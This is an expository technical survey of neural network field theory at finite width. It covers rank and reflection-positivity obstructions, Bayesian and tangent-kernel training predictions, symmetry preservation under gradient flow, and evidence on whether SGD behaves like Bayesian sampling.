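*Neural Network Field Theory at Finite Width*, from August 2026, examines what is lost when the infinite constructions stop at N units. Its simplest result concerns networks whose hidden units are fixed functions and whose only random parameters are the N output weights:

f(t) = f₀(t) + θ₁f₁(t) + … + θ_N f_N(t)

At N + 1 inputs, the values of each unit form a vector with N + 1 entries. Some nonzero vector of coefficients is perpendicular to all N of these vectors, so the linear combination of outputs with those coefficients is the same in every draw. The covariance matrix therefore has rank at most N. But the kernel e^(−|t−s|) gives an invertible covariance matrix for any number of distinct inputs, so every nontrivial linear combination of outputs varies between draws.

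Random lines with an offset are the case N = 2, and for them f(1) − 2f(2) + f(3) is always zero. Under the kernel e^(−|t−s|), this combination has variance 3.33. No joint distribution of the output weights can remove this mismatch, because the argument depends only on the number of units. The same argument applies to the kernels of all ordinary quantum-mechanical systems, which are mixtures of such exponentials.

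The paper also shows that the smallest possible squared error of N fixed units, averaged over the interval, is the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues after the first N. The truncated Karhunen–Loève expansion attains this minimum. For e^(−|t−s|) on an interval of length 1, 10 units miss at least 2.1% of the variance and 100 units miss at least 0.2%. A good approximation is therefore possible even though the obstruction rules out an exact match.

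The one-parameter construction, in which the digits of a single random number encode all the others, is compatible with the rank argument. The rank argument assumes that the parameters multiply fixed functions, whereas the construction builds an infinite sum from infinitely many digits of one number. A computer can store only finitely many digits. To encode the 961 parameters of the Liouville network at ordinary double precision, a single number would need about 15,000 decimal digits.

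Random frequencies are a more practical way to avoid the rank argument. The cosine network with Cauchy frequencies has exactly the kernel e^(−m|r|)/(2m) even at width one, because the kernel averages over all frequencies although each draw contains only one. The mismatch with the wanted distribution then appears in higher correlation functions.

In two or more dimensions, a unit σ(w·x + b) varies only in the direction of w, so all its frequencies lie on one line through the origin. A network of width N therefore has frequencies on at most N lines. Suppose its output is filtered to each of N + 1 regions of frequency space, placed so that no line through the origin meets two of them. In every draw of the parameters, at least one of the filtered outputs is zero, so the average product of their squares is zero. For a field theory that satisfies the standard axioms, including the decay of correlations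 at large separation, the filters can be chosen so that this average is positive. The network therefore cannot match all of the theory's correlation functions with 2N + 2 factors, whatever the joint distribution of its parameters. The proof covers one hidden layer, and the paper conjectures similar results for deep networks.

### What a computer can realise

Harvey proves a restriction that does not depend on the width or the number of layers. In two or more dimensions, a kernel that is continuous, finite at coincident points, reflection positive and invariant under translations, rotations and reflections must be constant. Reflection positivity is a requirement for a quantum theory. For a kernel, it means that for any set of points on one side of a plane, the matrix of kernel values between the points' mirror images and the points themselves has no negative eigenvalue.

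The proof uses the kernel as a function of distance from the mirror plane, after averaging the field along the plane. Reflection positivity makes this function convex. Rotation symmetry in two or more dimensions makes its slope zero at distance zero, so it never decreases. But no kernel exceeds its value at zero, so the function is constant. In one dimension there is nothing to average over, and the argument does not rule out e^(−|t|) because that kernel has a corner at zero.

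Cos-net's kernel K(r), proportional to exp(−r²/2), violates reflection positivity. For two points at distances 0.1 and 0.5 from the reflection plane, reflection positivity requires K(0.2) − 2K(0.6) + K(1) to be non-negative, but for exp(−r²/2) this equals −0.084.

Under its assumptions, the theorem rules out using a finite-width network as an exact quantum theory in two or more dimensions. Harvey shows that in one dimension, when the kernel is a sum of finitely many exponentials, the cosine network violates reflection positivity at every finite width, even though its kernel is exact.

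A weaker requirement is that the finite-width network be accurate only at distances well above 1/Λ, with its 1/N corrections serving as the interaction. The violations of reflection positivity would then have to be much smaller than the interaction at those distances. Harvey finds no general reason why they would be and thinks it unlikely, though the theorem does not exclude it.

Harvey endorses the option of treating the network as an approximation to an infinite-width theory with a cutoff Λ. Any wanted interaction must then come from statistical dependence between the parameters, and the 1/N error must be smaller than the cutoff error. If the cutoff is removed, averages of the field over a region can still be computed with reliable error bars, but exponentials of the field at a point cannot, because the variance of their estimates grows as a power of Λ in two dimensions and exponentially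 in higher dimensions.

Giving up rotation symmetry is another way to avoid the theorem's restriction. Multiplying independent cosine networks, one for each coordinate, gives the kernel e^(−m|x₁−y₁|) × … × e^(−m|x_d−y_d|), which is finite at coincident points and reflection positive across every coordinate plane. In two dimensions, its correlation at a distance of 1/m is 0.37 along an axis but 0.24 along a diagonal. Shrinking the lattice spacing removes a similar asymmetry in lattice simulations, but the product network has no corresponding parameter, since changing m also changes the target theory.

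## Using the initial distribution to predict what training does

At infinite width, the initial distribution determines the trained distribution under Bayesian inference and under gradient descent on the squared error. At finite width, training preserves some symmetries of the ensemble exactly. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training finds functions in proportion to their initial probability.

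### Bayesian inference with the initial kernel

Bayesian inference leaves every network in the ensemble as it is and changes only its weight, according to how well it fits the training data. Suppose that the labels y₁, …, y_n at the training inputs are the network's outputs plus independent normal noise of variance s². At infinite width, the outputs at the training inputs and at a new input x are jointly Gaussian. Their kernel K is the one calculated earlier, often under the name neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. The mean prediction is the conditional mean of this Gaussian:

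μ(x) = Σᵢⱼ K(x, xᵢ) [(K + s²I)⁻¹]ᵢⱼ yⱼ

Inside the square brackets, K is the n × n table of kernel values and I is the identity matrix. The remaining covariance between x and x′ is K(x, x′) minus the same sum with K(xⱼ, x′) in place of yⱼ, so it does not depend on the labels.

### Gradient descent with the tangent kernel

Gradient flow is gradient descent in the limit of small steps. Each parameter changes at the rate dθₐ/dt = −∂ₐL, where t is now training time and the loss is L = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

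df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with Θ(x, x′) = Σₐ ∂ₐf(x) ∂ₐf(x′)

Θ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. This equation is exact at any width, but Θ depends on the parameters and so changes during training. In a wide network with the factor 1/√N, each parameter moves by only about 1/√N. The many small movements together change the output by a finite amount, but their effect on Θ vanishes. In the limit Θ keeps its average initial value, and the equation has the solution

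f_t(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢⱼ Θ(x, xᵢ) [Θ⁻¹(I − e^(−Θt))]ᵢⱼ (yⱼ − f₀(xⱼ))

The trained output is linear in the initial function f₀, so it is again Gaussian. If f₀ has mean zero, averaging over initializations removes it and leaves the mean predictor

μ_t(x) = Σᵢⱼ Θ(x, xᵢ) [Θ⁻¹(I − e^(−Θt))]ᵢⱼ yⱼ

After long training the exponential disappears, and the formula becomes the noise-free Bayesian one with Θ in place of K. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, also give the covariance at every training time, which involves both kernels. They note that inverting the table usually takes too much computation. With 60,000 training images, the table has 3.6 billion entries. The usual alternative is to train networks from different initializations and average their outputs.

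### Why the two predictions differ

Gradient descent, unlike Bayesian inference, can give different predictions for two parameterizations of the same ensemble. For example, the random lines f(x) = wx + b, with w and b standard normal, can also be written as f(x) = wx + 2c, where c has standard deviation ½. Both versions have the kernel xx′ + 1, so after one training example with the label y at x = 1, Bayesian inference predicts a mean of 1.5y at x = 2 for both. The tangent kernel is xx′ + 1 for the first version and xx′ + 4 for the second, so gradient descent predicts 1.5y for the first but 1.2y for the second. A change in c has twice the effect of an equal change in b, so the second version fits the example mainly by moving the intercept.

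For one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, with C_w = 1, standard normal hidden weights and inputs of length 1 at an angle α, the gradients with respect to the output weights contribute K to the tangent kernel. The hidden weights add a second term:

Θ = K + (π − α) cos α / 2π

Given a single training input with the label 1, Bayesian inference predicts 0.61 for an input at 60 degrees to it and 0.32 for one at 90 degrees. Gradient descent predicts 0.47 and 0.16. Its variance at 90 degrees is slightly larger, at 0.462 compared with 0.449 for Bayesian inference.

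The difference disappears if one trains only the output weights. Θ is then proportional to K, and the fully trained networks have exactly the mean and covariance of the noise-free Bayesian posterior, so each training run produces one draw from it.

### The objection that features do not change

Both predictors describe networks that learn no new features, meaning their hidden units respond to inputs as they did at initialization. Gradient descent barely moves the hidden weights, and Bayesian inference uses the same K whatever the labels are. A deep network then amounts to regression with a kernel that does not adapt to the data.

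Theories of feature learning keep the function-space equations but let the kernels change. For gradient training, the equation for df/dt still holds, but the theory also needs an equation for Θ. For Bayesian inference at finite width, the kernel that changes is the random covariance S from the calculation of finite-width corrections. Given S, the Bayesian formula applies with S in place of K. Conditioning on the data gives more weight to hidden layers whose S makes the labels more probable. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of width 100 and an output variance of 1, observing an output of 2 raises the expected S at that input by roughly 7%. The shift falls as 1/N, but the effects of many training examples can add up.

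With the factor 1/N instead of 1/√N, and a learning rate increased to match, hidden units have to move by a finite amount to fit the labels, so features change even at infinite width. The initial function is zero everywhere in this limit, so the initial function density can no longer be used to predict what training does. Predictions have to follow the distribution of the hidden units' parameters instead. Yang and Hu used Yang's programs, described earlier, to find a suitable scaling for deep networks.

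### How gradient flow moves the parameter density

Gradient flow carries each parameter setting along with its probability. The density P_t(θ) therefore rises where the flow converges and falls where it spreads out:

∂P_t/∂t = Σ ∂ₐ(P_t ∂ₐL) = P_t Σ ∂ₐ∂ₐL + Σ (∂ₐP_t)(∂ₐL)

Maiti and colleagues give this equation. Halverson notes that the correlation functions at time t follow from the same parameter integrals as at initialization, with P_t in place of P.

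For f(x) = wx with w initially standard normal and a single training label y at x = 1, the loss is ½(w − y)². Each slope approaches y exponentially, so under P_t the slope is normal with mean y(1 − e^(−t)) and standard deviation e^(−t). Training breaks the initial ensemble's symmetry under f → −f unless y = 0.

Whether a symmetry persists depends on the loss and on how the transformation acts on the parameters. Suppose that absorbing the transformation changes θ into Aθ, and that three conditions hold:

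1. The initial density is symmetric, so Aθ has the same distribution as θ.
2. The loss is invariant: L(Aθ) = L(θ) for every θ.
3. The matrix A is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths and angles in parameter space.

Differentiating the second condition gives Aᵀ∇L(Aθ) = ∇L(θ). Since A is orthogonal, multiplying by A gives ∇L(Aθ) = A∇L(θ). If θ(t) follows the gradient flow, then so does Aθ(t), because its rate of change is −A∇L(θ) = −∇L(Aθ). If the flow from each starting point is unique, the flow that starts at Aθ₀ therefore reaches Aθ_t at time t. Aθ₀ and θ₀ have the same distribution, so Aθ_t and θ_t do too, and the ensemble keeps its symmetry at every training time and every width.

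The proof also works for gradient descent with finite steps, with or without momentum. It fails for optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate of the gradient separately. Adam preserves sign flips and reorderings of the parameters but not general rotations.

The two versions of the random lines show why A must be orthogonal. Exchanging slope and intercept leaves both initial ensembles unchanged, and it preserves the loss for a label y at x = 1, where the output is the sum of slope and intercept. In the first version, gradient flow gives the slope and intercept a mean of y/2 each. In the second, the exchange replaces (w, c) with (2c, w/2), which is not an orthogonal map, and gradient flow gives a mean slope of y/5 and a mean intercept of 4y/5.

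Maiti and colleagues give a narrower sufficient condition, in which the gradients of P and L are both multiples of the parameters that transform. Their example of a suitable loss for output rotations is the sum of |f(x)|² − |y|² over the training data. The labels only add a constant to this loss, so minimizing it drives all outputs to zero.

### Why class labels break output rotations

With the squared error, rotating the outputs by R has the same effect on the loss as rotating every label vector the other way, so the loss is invariant only if R leaves every training label unchanged. In the usual encoding for ten classes, a label has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If all ten classes occur, only the identity leaves every label unchanged, so the proof covers no other rotation. A network that has learned to classify also has a nonzero mean output, which most rotations would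 change.

At infinite width, the labels break the symmetry only through the mean of the trained networks. If the last layer's weights are normally distributed with equal variance, every output follows the same linear equation, and only the labels differ between outputs. The trained networks' deviations from their mean therefore remain symmetric under all rotations.

### The Fashion-MNIST experiment of 2021

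Maiti and colleagues tested whether the amount of symmetry at initialization affects accuracy after training. Their networks had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units and ten outputs, one for each class of clothing in the Fashion-MNIST images. They drew the initial output weights from normal distributions, with mean μ for k of the ten outputs and mean zero for the rest. They varied μ from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01 and k from 0 to 10. At each setting, they trained 20 networks for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

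Accuracy was highest for μ = 0 or k = 0 and fell as either increased. When the labels were inverted, with 0 for the correct class and 1 for the others, accuracy at k = 10 instead peaked at a μ of about 0.02 to 0.04. Maiti and colleagues concluded that breaking the symmetry helps if it moves the initial mean towards the labels by the right amount.

The mean initial output can explain both results without any role for symmetry. A hidden unit's average value was between 0.5 and 1, so the mean initial output was between 25μ and 50μ. In the normal encoding, the average label is 0.1, which the mean output matches when μ is between 0.002 and 0.004. The smallest nonzero μ tested, 0.01, is above this range. In the inverted encoding, the average label is 0.9, which the mean output matches when μ is between 0.018 and 0.036, close to the observed peak.

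The amount of symmetry also varied less than the paper assumes. The weights from each hidden unit to the outputs have equal variances and the same mean vector, so every rotation that leaves this vector unchanged is a symmetry of the ensemble. The paper states that only the rotations among the 10 − k outputs with mean zero are symmetries, but the full group has the same size for every nonzero μ and every k from 1 to 10. A loss of symmetry therefore cannot explain the steady fall in accuracy within that range, but the length of the mean vector, μ√k, does increase with both μ and k.

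A larger μ also changes the tangent kernel, and therefore the speed of training. A cleaner test would break the symmetry without changing the mean, for example by giving the weights of different outputs different variances.

### Ensembles trained on rotated data

Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples. If the training set contains every rotated copy of each image with the same label, rotating all inputs maps the set to itself, so the loss is unchanged. In a fully connected network, rotating the inputs has the same effect as applying an orthogonal transformation to the first-layer weights. By the proof above, the trained ensemble is symmetric under these rotations, so its average prediction is the same for any image and its rotated copies, even if the image is unlike the training data. If the labels rotate with the images, as when they mark an object's position,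 the average prediction is equivariant, meaning that it rotates with the image too.

A trained network's predictions can differ at two inputs where the average prediction over random initializations is the same. One example is an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on four two-dimensional inputs of length 1, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, all with the label 1. The tangent-kernel formula gives an average prediction of 0.88 at both 45 and 135 degrees, but the difference between one network's predictions at these two inputs has a standard deviation of 0.43. Averaging the predictions of 100 independently initialized networks reduces this standard deviation to 0.043.

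Gerken and Kessel first proved the result for infinitely wide networks and finite groups, using the tangent kernel. For a continuous group, such as all rotations, they bound the remaining error by how far any transformation can be from the nearest one in the augmented set. They also trained fully connected networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 lattice of magnetic spins, which does not change when the lattice rotates by 90 degrees. On inputs far from the training data, single networks' predictions varied between rotated copies by 82% of a typical energy, while the average predictions of large ensembles of wide networks varied by about 0.8%.

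In *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024), Nordenfors and Flinth removed the need for infinite width with an argument like the one above. They also covered stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small random batches, when each example is randomly transformed. A single step then no longer commutes with the transformation, but the gradient at Aθ has the same distribution as A times the gradient at θ, which is enough for the argument to hold.

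Their proof requires that the architecture can represent every transformed parameter setting. To test this condition, they trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on handwritten digits with 90-degree rotations. Some ensembles had filters whose shape is unchanged by these rotations, and others had asymmetric filters. They then counted how many of an image's four rotated versions, including the original, got the same label as the original:

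| Ensemble | Handwritten digits | Photographs, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric filters | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| Asymmetric filters, symmetric initial weights | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| Asymmetric filters, ordinary initial weights | 3.91 | 3.66 |

The order agrees with the theorem, but all three ensembles came close to the maximum of 4. The ensembles that started without the symmetry became more symmetric during training, which the theorem does not predict. Nordenfors and Flinth suggest that symmetric distributions may attract the training process.

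Later work has applied the idea to other kinds of averaging. In *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Dong, Flinth and Gerken (2026) derive conditions under which approximate Bayesian inference on augmented data gives an exactly equivariant average, and bound the error when those conditions don't hold. One of their three methods for strengthening the effect improved both equivariance and overall performance in their experiments. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) extends the error bound for partial augmentation from invariant to equivariant outputs. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) adds a regularization term to the loss to make a single network equivariant.

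### Does training sample from the initial distribution?

If we draw random networks and keep only those that label the whole training set S correctly, a function f that fits S appears with probability P(f)/P(S). Here P(S) is the total initial probability of all functions that fit S. Valle Pérez and colleagues reported in 2018 that two variants of SGD find Boolean functions with probabilities close to these, though they noted possible exceptions. If this held generally, the bias towards simple functions at initialization would largely explain why trained networks generalize (perform well on new data).

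The most detailed evidence in favour comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a fully connected network a million times to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images, and compared the results with a million samples from the NNGP posterior. They defined a function as the network's labelling of 100 test images, which gives about 10³⁰ possible functions. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. For the most common functions, the probabilities under SGD and under the posterior usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two sets of probabilities were also strongly correlated for convolutional and recurrent networks and for other optimizers.

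This comparison is limited in two ways. First, Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent. A function's probability then follows from 100 error rates, one for each image, so the agreement mainly means that both methods have high error rates on the same images. Second, the main comparison conditions the Gaussian process on outputs near +1 or −1, while drawing networks until one fits the training data conditions only on the signs of the outputs. In the earlier ReLU example with a single training input, a perpendicular input gets the same label with probability 0.68 if the output on the training input must be exactly 1, and 0.60 if it must only be positive. Mingard and colleagues also ran tests that condition on signs, but these needed expectation propagation, and the agreement was less close.

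Experiments that draw actual networks at random until one fits the training data have mostly found that SGD generalizes better. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, collected 2,000 random convolutional networks that correctly labelled 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. These networks averaged about 83% accuracy on new images, while SGD reached 96.3% with standard initial weights. An earlier study by Chiang and colleagues had found the two methods roughly equal. Peleg and Hein traced this to the large initial weights used in that study, which make SGD stop while the training images are still close to the decision boundary. With those weights, they also measured only 83.6% for SGD. Making the networks wider improved SGD's accuracy but had little effect on that of random networks.

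Drawing random weights until a network fits its training data can fail to generalize. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) proves this for a simple model that uses a product of weight matrices to recover a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements. As the width grows, random drawing becomes no better than ignoring the measurements. With linear or antisymmetric activations, the entries of the product become independent in the Gaussian limit, so the measured combinations contain no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small initial weights can still recover the matrix. It has to change the features to gain this advantage, because with linear activations the tangent-kernel limit also learns nothing about unmeasured combinations. Increasing the depth, by contrast, helps random drawing. For linear networks with suitably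 normalized weights, the paper proves that random drawing approaches perfect recovery as depth increases.

Other results favour random sampling. *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used methods from molecular simulation to measure how much of parameter space has a given training loss and test performance. At low training loss, typical networks generally had better test performance than those found by SGD. The effect was stronger in narrow networks.

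Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of training data explains the conflict, since the sampling experiments that favoured SGD used at most 32 training examples. With the Wang–Landau algorithm, they found the most common test accuracy among binary-weight networks that fit all the training images, and compared it with gradient descent. For their basic architecture, the accuracies in percent were:

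| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap in accuracy shrinks with more data, as it generally did for their deeper and wider networks, but the ratio of errors does not always shrink. On digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Gradient descent was still more accurate in every case at 600 images, so the proposed explanation relies on the accuracy gap continuing to shrink with larger training sets.

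Trained networks can differ from typical samples even when their test accuracy is the same. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic and were then made to memorize additional noisy data. Those sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, fell to about 75%.

The initial distribution therefore gives a reasonable first estimate of which test labellings a wide network will favour when training data are plentiful, but a poor estimate of accuracy with a few dozen examples. Scherlis and Belrose found smaller volumes around trained networks that generalize badly, but this does not show that such networks are rare. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that solutions with small individual volumes can still be common if there are many of them. As a more direct test, Scherlis and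 Belrose suggest estimating the total probability of all initializations from which training leads to a given behaviour.
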